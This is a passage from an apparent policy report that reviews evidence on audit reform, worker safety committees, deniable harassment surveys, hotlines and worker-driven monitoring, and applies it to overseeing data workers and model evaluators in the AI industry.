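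Under the new system, auditors had less to lose from a harsh report, and a false one was riskier. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but this is weaker evidence because they did not randomise the bonus's timing. The trial also lasted only two years, and they warn that the re-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively estimate the benefit at $7,300.

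The trial is strong evidence against letting a company pick its own auditor, but it is not evidence for giving workers power, because reporting improved without any input from the plants' workers. Supporters of professional or state auditors could cite it with at least as much justification as supporters of worker-run monitoring.

An AI regulator could copy much of the Gujarat design by assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a levy on developers and having a second team rerun a fifth of the tests. But it would need a pool of qualified evaluators, and probably far fewer organisations could test an advanced AI model than the 42 audit firms that took part in Gujarat in the first year. Pollution also has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement. Two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, so a gap between their scores would be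 weaker evidence of cheating than a gap between two readings from the same chimney.

### Safety committees that buyers enforced

After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers, the government required factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees. Each committee has equal numbers of workers and managers, but management appoints the president. It must assess the factory's risks every quarter, investigate accidents and recommend improvements. Factory owners saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining and resisted them, and the government did little to enforce the law.

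Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, examined what happened when foreign buyers enforced the law on safety committees. The buyers were the 29 clothing and retail companies of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which several US retailers had formed after refusing to sign the Accord, a binding safety agreement with labour unions. The trial covered 84 of their suppliers, which employed nearly 92,000 people, and randomly assigned 41 to the Alliance's programme. Two workers and two managers from each committee received two days of training, and the committee drew up a plan of legally required activities. The Alliance then monitored progress on the plan for six months by email, phone and site visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to comply risked losing every Alliance member as a customer. The other factories had to go through the programme after the study.

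All but one of the factories already had a committee on paper, so the trial measured what enforcement added to an existing committee. Many of these committees did very little, and only 15% had ever assessed the factory's risks. In 10% of factories, at least one worker representative said managers had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's work.

The table gives the results from the first months of the programme. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

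| Outcome | Difference that enforcement made | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's compliance with the law | Up 0.22 standard deviations | Strong (0.10 to 0.33) |
| Index of safety conditions and awareness | Up 0.16 standard deviations | Fairly strong (0.03 to 0.28) |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic each day | Down about 16% | Suggestive, from 62 factories |
| Injuries in the official register | Up about 25% | Could easily be chance |
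| Job satisfaction and mental well-being | Down 0.14 standard deviations | Borderline |
| Wages | Down about 1% | Could be anything from a 7% fall to a 4% rise |
| Number of employees | Down about 1% | Could be anything from a 5% fall to a 3% rise |
| Labour productivity | Up 4–11% | Depends on how the analysis treats one factory that partly shut down |

By the second visit, 56% of committees in the programme had assessed their factory's risks, compared with 15% of other committees. Inspectors were more likely to find workers wearing protective equipment and using machines with proper guards. Expensive building repairs did not speed up, and workers knew no more about safety than before.

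The injury figures are as hard to interpret as a rise in complaints, because a stronger committee may both prevent injuries and make workers more willing to record them. Boudreau therefore used several measures and ranked them by how much a change in reporting could distort them, from an outside inspector's checklist (least) to the official register (most). Clinic visits fell while the register showed more minor injuries, which would fit fewer injuries and more reporting, although neither result is firm. An AI company that opened a new reporting channel would need a measure of faults that didn't depend on complaints.

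Factories might also have told researchers what they wanted to hear. Boudreau points out in the *Supplement to "Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law"* that this would bias the results only if the programme changed how truthfully people answered. Statistical checks found no sign that it had. The Alliance helped fund the research, but no funder could review or veto the paper.

The programme raised compliance by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half of the factories and by only 0.08 in the rest. Boudreau used how often managers met with workers about production as a rough guide to the quality of management. Safety seemed to follow the same pattern, though that difference could be chance. The fall in job satisfaction came from the poorly managed factories. Boudreau suggests that workers there may have learned that their employer was unwilling or unable to work with them. If so,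 a committee that can't get anything done may be worse than no committee, whereas Du and Okolo warn only that a board without authority would change little.

A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, compliance was still about 0.22 standard deviations higher, but the safety advantage had halved, and what remained could have been due to chance. Job satisfaction had recovered, and in the better-managed factories it was higher than in comparable factories outside the programme.

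The trial also showed that the buyers' monitoring, although it improved safety, missed a basic failure in more than a third of the factories. Among 36 factories that had taken part by the second visit, the researchers found 13 where the committee had not assessed the risks, but the Alliance's records showed that all 13 committees had. A couple of factories had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

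The committees could investigate and the buyers could impose consequences, but workers did not run the monitoring. The committees met about 50% more often, yet worker representatives did not report taking a larger part in the meetings, and Boudreau thinks managers may have done much of the extra talking. The results support company channels with worker input more than they support worker-run monitoring, at least when a powerful customer insists that the channels work.

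An AI company could take the buyer's role by requiring its vendors to run joint committees and threatening to take its business elsewhere. This might work for complaints about unpaid hours or distressing material, because those problems arise at the vendor. It is much less promising for reports of faults in the AI model, because the company may have to delay its own product if it acts on a rater's warning, whereas a clothing retailer that enforces the use of machine guards is correcting somebody else's factory. A regulator or another outsider would have to take the buyer's role for those reports.

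### Reports that a worker can deny

A committee can't investigate a problem if everyone is afraid to mention it. Victims and witnesses of harassment often stay silent because they fear retribution or damage to their reputation (Columbia Business School research brief, 2023). In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a way to protect them. They surveyed 2,245 workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone (J-PAL, *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*).

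The researchers call their main method hard garbling. The survey automatically records a random selection of answers as complaints, even if the worker reported no harassment. Suppose that 1,000 workers answer a yes-or-no question about harassment, and that the survey turns 20% of all answers into complaints. It would work like this:

1. A worker who answers yes always goes down as a complaint. A worker who answers no has a 20% chance of going down as one too.
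2. Suppose 50 workers answer yes and 950 answer no. On average, the survey records the 50 real complaints and turns 190 of the noes into complaints, for a total of 240.
3. A manager who obtained the list could not tell who had complained. Only 50 of the 240 people on it, or about 21%, actually said yes. Each of them can plausibly blame the computer.
4. The overseer can still work out the overall rate. If *g* is the share of answers that the survey picks and *p* is the share of workers who say yes, the share of recorded complaints is *r* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*p*. Rearranging gives *p* = (*r* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), which here is (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 5%.

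Random inspections of vendors would give workers the same kind of cover.

When the survey recorded workers' answers directly, Boudreau and colleagues found that 1.5% reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. Hard garbling raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%, to about 5.9%, 6.7% and 14.4%. Each rate rose by between four and five percentage points, but the relative increases differed because the starting rates did. Direct recording had captured only about a quarter of the physical and sexual harassment that workers would report under hard garbling, but more than two-thirds of the threats.

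So underreporting was worst for physical and sexual harassment. An overseer who relied on direct questions would have believed threats were more than six times as common as physical harassment, whereas the ratio in the garbled answers was about two and a half.

The experiment measured reports, not confirmed harassment. Deniability also protects a worker who invents a complaint, so some of the additional reports could be false. But a worker gains little from inventing a complaint that will only be counted in a statistic, and fear is the more natural explanation for a rate as low as 1.5%.

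In a more recent summary, the same team (González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues) says that two other methods, building rapport with workers and removing their team's name from the answers, did not increase reporting. Removing the name also makes it impossible to calculate which teams have a problem. The researchers found that harassment was widespread, not limited to a few bad managers, and that victims were often isolated within their teams. A scheme that waits for several people on the same team to complain would therefore miss many victims.

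The method needs a fairly large group. If the survey picks each answer separately with a 20% chance, it will usually pick between one and seven answers from a team of 20, and that variation would hide one real complaint. On a project with 300 raters, an overseer could probably detect a problem that 10% of them reported, but not one that 1% reported.

Managers also have to understand and believe that the reports are garbled. In the example, 190 workers who said nothing would appear on the list of complaints, and a manager who thought every complaint was real might punish them.

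Hard garbling applies only to the power to report, but it would suit remote data work better than most of these schemes because survey respondents don't need to share a building. A regulator or union could ask every rater on a project whether a supervisor had threatened to remove tasks from people who raised problems. The workers should answer on their own phones, since some vendors install monitoring software on their computers. The method is much less useful for reporting faults in a model. Garbled answers might reveal that many raters on a project had been told to ignore dangerous replies, but they can't include the replies themselves without giving the reporters away. An inspector could use the answers to decide where to look but would still have to find the fault.

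### Test reports to company hotlines

Most large companies already offer a reporting channel. US law effectively requires listed companies to let employees report accounting problems anonymously. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested whether these hotlines work. The 2018 working version, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, describes the test in detail.

Soltes drew 250 firms at random from 685 large US companies, then called their phone lines and followed the links to their reporting websites. Where a firm accepted reports online or by email, Soltes also sent it up to four inquiries over two months, in random order. They concerned:

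- a city councillor who wanted to use the company's car park for a child's school
- invoices that a department was holding back
- a colleague who appeared in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally
- an employee who did not drink for religious reasons and saw a client's account go to colleagues who did

Soltes met at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 of the 250 firms. Another 19 were impossible to test, in some cases because the contact details were on an internal website. Of the 231 firms tested, 21% had an obstacle, plus or minus about five percentage points. A firm with an obstacle could still have a way to receive reports, such as a working phone line alongside a faulty website. The most common obstacle was a link that led only to the general page of an outside hotline provider. Of the 53 obstacles, 16 were of kinds that Soltes considered serious enough to block a channel, such as disconnected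 phone lines and email addresses that bounced.

Some of the failures would have exposed the person reporting. One supposedly anonymous email hotline accepted messages only from the company's own accounts. At another firm, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an "anonymous" report. Thirteen percent of firms openly discouraged anonymous reports, and firms with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do so.

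Companies usually responded once a report got through. They answered about 90% of 638 inquiries within two weeks, in under five days on average. This counts against the view that hotlines are purely for show. However, the replies varied in quality, and a reply does not show that a company investigated. Asked about the car park, 46 firms gave a definite answer without seeking more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. Soltes also quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who found that more than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to the same theft scheme before anyone investigated it properly. The manager put the cost of the delay at over $100,000.

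Soltes did not reply to requests for more details, so the test could not show whether a firm would have solved a real problem. The sample leaves out small companies, which have fewer compliance staff and may do worse. Soltes also asked for advice about conduct that might become a violation, and did not accuse anyone who could retaliate.

Outside providers operated most of these hotlines, but all of them belonged to the company receiving the complaint, so none offered the power to report to someone independent. But the failures that Soltes found would matter even more for data workers. A rater employed by a vendor has no access to the AI company's internal website and no email account there, so a hotline that works for the company's own engineers could be closed to most of the people who train its models.

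Anyone could repeat this test on AI companies and vendors at little cost. A union or regulator could send questions through each advertised channel, including the anonymous support hotline that Scale AI says it offers, and publish how many got a useful reply. Ideally, it would send some from outside the AI company's own systems, as a contractor would have to.

### Where data work differs from a factory

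Some of the causes in these studies probably apply to the AI industry too. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. A freelance rater may have even more reason than a garment worker to stay silent, because a vendor can stop offering tasks without dismissing anyone or explaining why.

The main difference is that a garment worker usually knows what has happened to her and a trained inspector can see that a machine has no guard, whereas a rater may not know whether an odd answer is a fault, an experiment or what the client wants. Deniability and independent channels could make raters more willing to report faults they recognise, but helping them recognise more faults would take better training or more access to information.

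Data projects can also end too quickly for a committee to form. In Bangladesh, it often took many months to organise fair elections for the bodies that choose worker representatives, and the Alliance's programme then took another six months. Katya's project at Mercor stopped after two days. Workers on such projects would need representatives who cover the whole vendor or industry and keep their posts when a project ends.

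Penalties are also harder to arrange for AI companies. The regulator in Gujarat could have a plant's electricity cut off, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories from its members' supply chains over five and a half years. But a regulator that received an honest report about an AI model might find that no law had been broken.

In-house red teamers are in some ways closer to the Gujarat auditors than to the garment workers. They are specialists whose findings can delay a release, and they depend on the company for promotion. An outside team could rerun a random share of their tests, as the engineering colleges did with the pollution readings. The outside team would also have to try attacks that the company never assigned, because re-checks like those in Gujarat can catch a false result but not a problem that nobody tested for.

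Researchers could run a trial with data workers. One experiment has already involved Turkopticon, a site where workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate the customers who post tasks, but it concerned how customers treat workers. To study oversight, researchers could plant known faults in chatbot answers and randomise whether teams of raters get an independent channel, a deniable survey or only their usual supervisor. Because the researchers would know where every fault was, they could count the faults each team caught and missed, and its false alarms. This was not possible in the garment studies, because nobody had a complete record of the injuries and harassment.

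## Worker-driven monitoring on farms and in garment factories

None of those trials tested worker-driven monitoring, in which workers' organisations set the standards and a complaint can lead to an employer losing its customers. The Fair Food Program, which began on Florida tomato farms in 2010, has the longest record of any such scheme. Nobody assigned farms to it at random, so the evidence on cause and effect is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat or Bangladesh. But the program combines all four monitoring powers, and its record shows how growers respond over many years.

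### How the Fair Food Program works

Farmworkers in Immokalee, Florida, founded the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a human rights organisation, in the early 1990s. The coalition first put pressure on growers. *Ripe to be Heard*, by Mieres and McGrath, explains that growers had little power themselves because large buyers dominated the tomato trade. In 2001 the coalition began targeting the buyers with a boycott of Taco Bell, whose parent company signed the first agreement in 2005.

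Growers held out longer. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that Florida's tomato growers' association threatened a $100,000 fine for any member that worked with the coalition. The association dropped the threat after a member left to sell to chains that had accepted the coalition's terms. In 2010, more than 90% of the association's growers agreed to take part.

The Fair Food Standards Council, a separate body, monitors the farms. According to the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025), the program works like this:

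- Fourteen large food companies have signed legally binding contracts with the coalition. They must favour farms in good standing and stop buying from any farm that the program suspends. They also pay a premium, originally a penny a pound, and 87% of it goes to the workers.
- Growers accept a code of conduct that the coalition drew up from workers' own experience. They must hire workers directly instead of through labour contractors.
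- Current and former farmworkers explain the code to crews on the farm, during paid hours and usually shortly before an audit.
- Workers can call a complaint line at any time of day and reach one of the council's investigators.
- The council's auditors inspect payrolls, fields and housing, sometimes unannounced, and interview at least half of the workers present.
- The council suspends farms for forced or child labour, or for failing to correct other serious violations. A suspended farm can't sell to any of the 14 buyers until it passes another audit.

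The rule on buckets, for example, came from workers' experience. Supervisors used to make pickers heap tomatoes above the rim, so they picked roughly one unpaid bucket's worth for every eight to ten buckets they were paid for. An auditor who compared payslips with the number of buckets would have found no discrepancy. The code now defines what a full bucket looks like, which raised some workers' pay by up to 10%.

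Workers run only part of the program. They shaped the code, and they teach it to one another and report violations. Professional investigators under a retired judge have access to records and investigate, and the buyers impose the consequences. So the program combines worker-run monitoring with professional auditing, two approaches that can look like rivals.

It also relies on audits to find what workers don't report. Workers may not know about every problem on a farm, and new workers may not trust the complaint line. When growers began employing Mexican guest workers in 2014, for example, the council's audits found that recruiters in Mexico were charging illegal fees. Workers then suggested ways to fix this, according to Mieres and McGrath. Since January 2017, growers in the program have had to recruit Mexican guest workers through Mexico's national employment service.

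### From complaint to remedy

In the 2022–23 season, workers made a series of complaints that a supervisor was sexually harassing them. The Fair Food Standards Council describes what followed:

1. Its investigators looked into the complaints with the grower's cooperation and found that the supervisor had harassed workers.
2. The supervisor received a final disciplinary notice and could keep his job only if he apologised publicly to the workers he normally supervised.
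3. The council wrote the apology and the grower approved it. Senior managers and program staff attended the meeting where he delivered it.
4. In the next harvest season, auditors interviewed 20 people who worked on or near his crew. All 20 said that he had stopped.

If the harassment had involved physical contact, the code would have required the grower to dismiss him. A grower that rejects a proposed remedy can take the council to arbitration, but only one has done so.

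The follow-up interviews are a useful check, but 20 reassuring answers are only moderate evidence that the harassment had stopped. If two of those workers were still being harassed and each had a 50% chance of telling the auditors, there would be a 25% chance that neither did.

Retaliation continued after the program began, but protection from it improved with time. On 91% of farms, the council found no retaliation after the fourth season in the program. On the rest, one or two supervisors had retaliated or made threats, but nobody had lost a job. The program gave workers somewhere to report retaliation, and the council's tables list just over 100 violations of the retaliation rules found through complaints since 2011.

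### What happened to about 4,000 complaints

The council publishes the outcome of complaints season by season. Adding up the seasons from 2011 to 2024 gives the following totals.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators confirmed a violation, and the grower agreed to a remedy | 1,334 | 32% |
| No confirmed violation, but the grower agreed to a remedy | 1,312 | 32% |
| Not valid, or the code did not cover the worker | 628 | 15% |
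| Employer outside the program | 361 | 9% |
| Information only | 340 | 8% |
| Investigators could not look into it | 178 | 4% |
| Still under investigation | 7 | Less than 1% |

Investigators therefore confirmed a violation in about 41% of the complaints they could assess, which are those in the first three rows. In the earlier example of workers checking 100,000 items, only 4% of reports were true. Farmworkers' reports are right much more often because they mostly describe things that have happened to them. Data workers' complaints about unpaid hours or threats would probably resemble the farm complaints, but their reports of faults in a model might be closer to the example.

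The second row shows why companies shouldn't treat every unconfirmed complaint as a false alarm. In nearly a third of all cases, the grower agreed to change something even though investigators had confirmed no violation. A company that closed these cases as unfounded would have missed those improvements.

Most workers preferred to complain to an outsider. Of the complaints whose source the council lists, about 72% came directly to the council, 17% came through the coalition, and only 11% came through growers, who must pass on every complaint within two days. This supports giving data workers the power to report to someone independent, even when a vendor already has its own hotline.

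The council has resolved 54% of cases within two weeks and another 19% within a month, but it has become slower. The share that took at least four weeks rose from 13% in 2014–15 to 47% in 2022–23, then fell to 40% the next season. The council says this is because more cases now involve problems outside the code, where a remedy takes longer to negotiate. The number of complaints can't be the cause, because the council received only about half as many in those two later seasons as in 2014–15. The delay matters most for people on short contracts, such as a data worker whose two-week project might end before even a typical case was resolved.

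### How far to trust the monitor's own figures

The council has found one case of forced labour on participating farms, in 2016, after a grower ignored the program's list of banned supervisors. It has confirmed 25 cases of sexual harassment with physical contact, none of them since January 2022. Growers' average compliance score rose from 54 out of 100 when they joined to 83 after two years.

But the council wrote this report about its own scheme. The council investigates the complaints, decides which are valid and scores the growers, and it has an interest in attracting more buyers and donors. Readers can't check whether it wrongly dismissed any complaints. The report also gives 3,919 complaints in one place and 4,302 in another, while the outcomes add up to 4,160, but these differences are too small to change the overall findings.

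The report is more believable because it includes some unflattering findings. In each of their first two years in the program, nearly 20% of growers seriously obstructed the council, for instance by coaching or intimidating workers before interviews. Such violations then fell by 85%. An auditor who visited only once would probably have believed some of the coached answers.

The absence of confirmed cases since January 2022 is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that physical harassment has stopped. Farmworkers may keep quiet about harassment in interviews, as many Bangladeshi garment workers did in direct surveys.

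The same doubt applies to enforcement. The council has suspended growers eight times, but it has suspended none since 2019 and put none on probation since 2018. It believes the possibility of losing buyers now keeps growers in line, which may be right, and the early suspensions would have made that threat credible. But the figures would look the same if the council had grown too friendly with growers. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed addressing this problem by letting rival groups look at the same evidence. Here, an outside team could reinvestigate a random sample of closed complaints.

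### Birth weights as an independent measure

Birth records are a useful check because neither growers nor the council controls them. Rubalcaba and Ortega (2025), in *Worker-Driven Social Responsibility and Infant Health*, used confidential US records from 2006 to 2018 to examine how infants' health changed when the program arrived. The program's adoption was associated with fewer low-weight births (under 2.5 kilograms) among foreign-born mothers from Latin America.

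*New Research Links Better Pay and Safer Conditions to Healthier Babies*, an article in The Packer, a trade newspaper for fruit and vegetable growers, reports that the reduction in underweight births was 10%. If 70 in every 1,000 babies would otherwise have been underweight, that would mean seven fewer. Rubalcaba told the newspaper that gestational diabetes and high blood pressure were also less common among mothers.

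The Packer describes these women as workers on participating farms. But US birth records don't list a mother's employer, and Rubalcaba and Ortega describe the group only as foreign-born mothers from Latin America. Many of them probably had no link to the program. If only a quarter of the mothers benefited, the program would have had to cut their risk by 40% to produce a 10% reduction overall. So either the effect on farmworkers was very large, or the benefits spread to their neighbours, or something else that changed in the same places contributed.

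Even if the program caused the whole improvement, it might have done so through the wage premium alone, not the monitoring. The Packer reports that the premium and stricter enforcement against wage theft together raised workers' incomes by 24%. Rubalcaba thinks better working conditions mattered too.

Research on other programmes doesn't settle this. *Social Assistance Programs and Birth Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers a Mexican scheme that gave poor families cash on conditions that included attending health check-ups. The scheme cut low-weight births by about 4.5 percentage points, from 10.3%. But Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Rafkin (2026) found no evidence that enrolling in US food stamps after a 1979 reform improved infants' health, although earlier research on the launch of food stamps found higher birth weights. Extra money can plausibly make a difference of this size, but it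 doesn't always.

The program also raises workers' income through both premiums and monitoring, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Buyers have paid more than $50 million in premiums, while complaints and audits have recovered only about $640,000 in unpaid wages. The recovered wages understate the gains from monitoring because they leave out what workers gained when growers installed accurate time clocks and stopped demanding overfilled buckets. Growers might have gone back to the old practices if nobody had been checking. To separate the two effects, researchers would need farms that paid the premium without being monitored, and the program has none. The birth records are therefore evidence for premiums and monitoring together, but only weak evidence for giving workers monitoring power.

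### What factory audits missed

Company-led audits have a much worse record with some of the gravest dangers. In August 2012, the Italian firm RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. A court eventually found that arsonists had started it, but barred windows and locked exits, which a safety inspection should have found, had trapped many of the victims.

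Before Rana Plaza collapsed, auditors working for foreign buyers or their associations had inspected at least two of the factories in the building. Their audits dealt mainly with working conditions and did not test whether the structure was sound. According to the Fair Food Standards Council, survivors had seen cracks but were afraid they would lose their jobs if they reported them.

The council tells a similar story about Immokalee before the program began. Auditors sponsored by the food industry toured local farms and announced that they had found no slave labour. Later that day, workers whose boss had locked them in a truck at night broke out through the roof and went to the authorities. Their identity cards showed that they had worked on some of the farms the auditors had toured.

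We can't use these cases to estimate how often social audits fail, because people remember them for their terrible outcomes. They do show that a certified workplace can have lethal hazards, and that workers may know about a danger the auditor missed. But only some of this knowledge would have been enough by itself. For example, a garment worker can see a crack, but an engineer has to judge whether the building will collapse.

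### The Bangladesh Accord

Brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh in the weeks after Rana Plaza. It combined engineers' expertise with workers' complaints. Its designers drew on the Fair Food Program, and some Bangladeshi workers' organisations had consulted the coalition in Florida. More than 200 clothing brands eventually joined. Brands and unions held equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the Accord, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair.

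Independent engineers checked each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection, published what they found and set deadlines for repairs. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the work. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. Most earlier codes of conduct did not give unions this power.

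According to Global Deal's *Achieving effective human rights due diligence in the garment and textile industry*, workers or anyone else could file a complaint with the Accord in the local language and remain anonymous, and the Accord then told the unions and the brands supplied by the factory. Telling the brands at once made it harder for a manager to hide a complaint. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Bangladesh* (2019), a study of the complaints and the Accord's responses, concluded that the system protected workers and gave them access to remedies. The forum was not neutral, because it had signed the Accord as a witness.

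Engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories. By 2020 the owners had fixed over 90% of the faults found in the first round of inspections, though many had missed their deadlines. These repairs are stronger evidence than a compliance score because another engineer can inspect a fire door or a strengthened column. It is less clear how much workers' complaints contributed, because the first inspections would have found most of the faults without them.

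The unions brought arbitration cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to get suppliers' factories repaired in time. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win* describes a unanimous ruling in The Hague, the first test of the system, that allowed the cases to go ahead. Both brands then settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the agreement, but the unions could not have brought the cases under a voluntary code.

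The Accord's independence came into dispute when it left Bangladesh. Factory owners and the government wanted a national body to take over, and a court case threatened to shut the Accord's local office. In June 2020 its inspections and complaints passed to the RMG Sustainability Council, which gives factory owners, brands and unions equal numbers of seats. Labour groups feared that owners would use their seats to weaken enforcement. Supporters expected a national institution with the owners' consent to last longer than a foreign one that the owners resented.

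The brands' duties remained binding under a successor agreement, the International Accord. The complaints system has also expanded since the handover, with the International Accord's *Statement* (2025) announcing that it would handle more than safety complaints from mid-November 2025. Singsit (2025), in *BGMEA concerned over Bangladesh RSC's labour rights expansion*, lists wages, overtime, contracts and severance pay among the new subjects, and reports that the factory owners' association had concerns about the change. The owners' seats therefore haven't stopped the scheme from widening, but capture could still take a less visible form, such as more lenient decisions on individual complaints.

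IndustriALL, the global union federation that helped create the agreement, counts 297 brand signatories and about 2.5 million workers covered in Bangladesh, but the current version runs only until the end of 2026. Monitoring power that depends on a fixed-term contract can disappear if the brands lose interest in renewing it.

Milk with Dignity, a smaller scheme in Vermont, has a similar weakness. It has so few buyers that one company's decision to leave could end it. The scheme began in 2017, when the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's signed a binding contract with Migrant Justice, an organisation of dairy workers. Ben & Jerry's requires its milk suppliers to follow a code that the workers wrote. One dairy worker said she now gets days off, vacations and sick pay and can speak up without fear of being fired. The scheme shows that workers on scattered farms can use the model.

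### Which employers take part, and who puts pressure on them

Selection makes it hard to generalise from these schemes. Growers who join the Fair Food Program because they want to treat workers well might have improved conditions without it. ProPublica reported in December 2025 that the program included about 50 of the nearly two million farms in the United States. That comparison understates its reach, because many farms hire no workers, but the program still covers only a small minority of farmworkers.

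This objection is weaker for the original tomato growers, because most of Florida's industry joined at about the same time, after years of resistance and under pressure from customers. It is stronger for farms that joined more recently, some of which did so for government grants under a programme that began in 2023. Jon Esformes, whose company was the first to sign, told ProPublica that about a tenth of his managers left in the first year, some because he fired them. A less committed owner might have kept them and obstructed the auditors.

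The schemes also can't force powerful buyers to join. The fast-food chain Wendy's and the supermarket chain Kroger have stayed out despite protests, and most buyers that did join apply the program to only a few crops. Schueler (2026) reported in *World's largest houseplant company faces pressure to sign onto worker protections* that campaigners were still pressing the grower Costa Farms in September 2026 to join Planting Justice, another worker-designed scheme. When buyers refuse to join, no one imposes consequences for the problems workers know about.

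Large farms find it easier to take part. When Esformes's company stopped using labour contractors, it already had a personnel department that it could expand. A small farmer who speaks no Spanish may depend on a contractor to recruit and supervise the crew. The council offers such farmers help, but some still think the audits and paperwork are not worth the trouble.

Mieres and McGrath point out that the coalition is not a trade union and that the code doesn't include freedom of association, the right of workers to organise and choose their own representatives. US labour law excludes farmworkers from its main protections for union organising, and the coalition concluded that an ordinary union would have been impossible in Immokalee. Mieres and McGrath see the program as another way for workers to speak collectively. But workers who disagree with the coalition can't vote it out as a union's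 members could.

Their evidence can't settle how well the coalition represents farmworkers. They interviewed 16 people in 2016, including buyers, growers and staff of the coalition and the council, but list no ordinary farmworkers. The coalition helped arrange the visits. They also saw the program directly by attending an audit and a worker-education session, but that doesn't replace asking workers in private whether they trust it.

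### What AI supply chains have and lack

The farm and factory schemes share most of the features in this table, and data work already has some of them.

| Feature of the schemes | Position in AI supply chains |
|---|---|
| Buyers with power over many suppliers | Present, because a few AI companies are vital customers for vendors |
| Binding contracts between buyers and workers' organisations | Missing, because AI companies sign contracts with vendors |
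| Standards that workers helped to set | Mostly missing |
| A complaint line outside the employer's control | Rare |
| Inspectors with access to records | Records are plentiful, but the companies hold them |
| Workers who know whose product they are making | Often missing |
| Loss of sales for persistent violations | Possible for vendors, but not arranged for faults in an AI model |

AI companies are better placed than many supermarkets to make such a scheme work for pay and working conditions. Vendors' systems often record when a worker opened a task, how long it took and what it paid. An investigator with access to those logs could check a complaint about unpaid time in minutes, whereas the Fair Food Program first had to make growers install reliable clocks. The investigator would also need workers' contact details to interview a sample of them in private, because they don't gather in one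 place as farmworkers do.

The rule against labour contractors would be much harder to copy. On the farms, it made one identifiable employer responsible for each worker. AI companies rely on vendors partly so they can start and stop projects quickly, and they are unlikely to hire hundreds of thousands of people directly. They could instead name themselves in each worker's contract and accept responsibility for wages and retaliation if the vendor defaults. A worker could then hold the AI company responsible when a platform closes an account without explanation.

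A more basic obstacle is that somebody has to sign an agreement on the workers' behalf. The coalition spent almost two decades organising before the growers agreed, and many of its members lived in the same town, an advantage scattered data workers lack. Existing unions could sign for data workers, as unions did for garment workers in Bangladesh, but they would need to show that freelancers had some say in the agreement.

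An AI company's large customers could take the supermarkets' place when the fault is in the model, since the model is the company's own product. A hospital group, for example, could refuse to renew its contract with an AI company that stopped independent investigators from following up raters' warnings about dangerous medical answers. Hospitals would have a stronger interest in those warnings than supermarkets had in tomato pickers' complaints, because their own patients would be at risk.

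## Statistical studies of unions, protection from retaliation and hotlines

The farm and factory schemes covered few employers and combined several powers, so it is hard to tell what each power contributed. US workplaces offer more cases and more variety. Only some coal mines had unions, some state courts forbade retaliatory firing years before others, and staff used hotlines far more at some companies than at others. These differences were not assigned at random, so the reliability of each result depends on how similar the workplaces were in other ways.

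### Unions and injuries in coal mines

The United Mine Workers of America has safety committees at individual mines. The committees carry out their own inspections and accompany federal inspectors. Under a contract with the employers, they can also shut down a dangerous section of a mine in extreme cases. Evidence from union mines is therefore relevant to the powers to investigate and to impose consequences.

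Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union mines among about 2,600 US underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. She adjusted for factors such as mine size, age, region and past safety record. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of injury | Rate in union mines | How easily it goes unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic, such as repetitive strain | 35% higher | Most easily |
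| All injuries | 15% higher | Fairly easily |
| Traumatic, such as fractures and amputations | 24% lower (14–32%) | With difficulty |
| Deaths | 65% lower (29–83%) | Hardly ever |

Recorded rates of minor and serious injuries can move in opposite directions because a crushed hand is usually recorded whether or not the miner trusts the employer, while a bad back is recorded only if the miner reports it and the employer accepts that work caused it. If unions reduced minor injuries by the same 24% as traumatic ones, the 35% rise in recorded minor injuries would mean that each one was about 77% more likely to be recorded in a union mine (1.35 / 0.765 ≈ 1.77). Some of that increase could come from exaggerated claims that a union encouraged, but fear of reprisal in non-union mines would produce the same pattern.

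The main rival explanation is that union mines differed in ways Morantz couldn't measure. Their miners were older, for example, and may have been more experienced. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would hide part of the benefit. But operators who neglect safety may also be good at defeating unions, which would exaggerate it.

One way to check is to follow the same mines before and after they gain or lose a union. Among 164 such mines, deaths were still much lower in the union years, but the difference in traumatic injuries shrank to about 10% and could have been due to chance. Morantz gives this result little weight because more than half of these mines also went through a major disruption, such as a new operator or a halving of production. The mines are unusual, but the result still weakens the case that unions caused the whole difference.

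The reduction in traumatic injuries appeared only in the larger half of mines, and it was small and uncertain before the late 1990s. Morantz suggests that small mines struggle to keep a committee active, and that the union needed years to train enough people. A committee of raters at a small vendor with high turnover would face both problems.

### Close union elections and safety inspections

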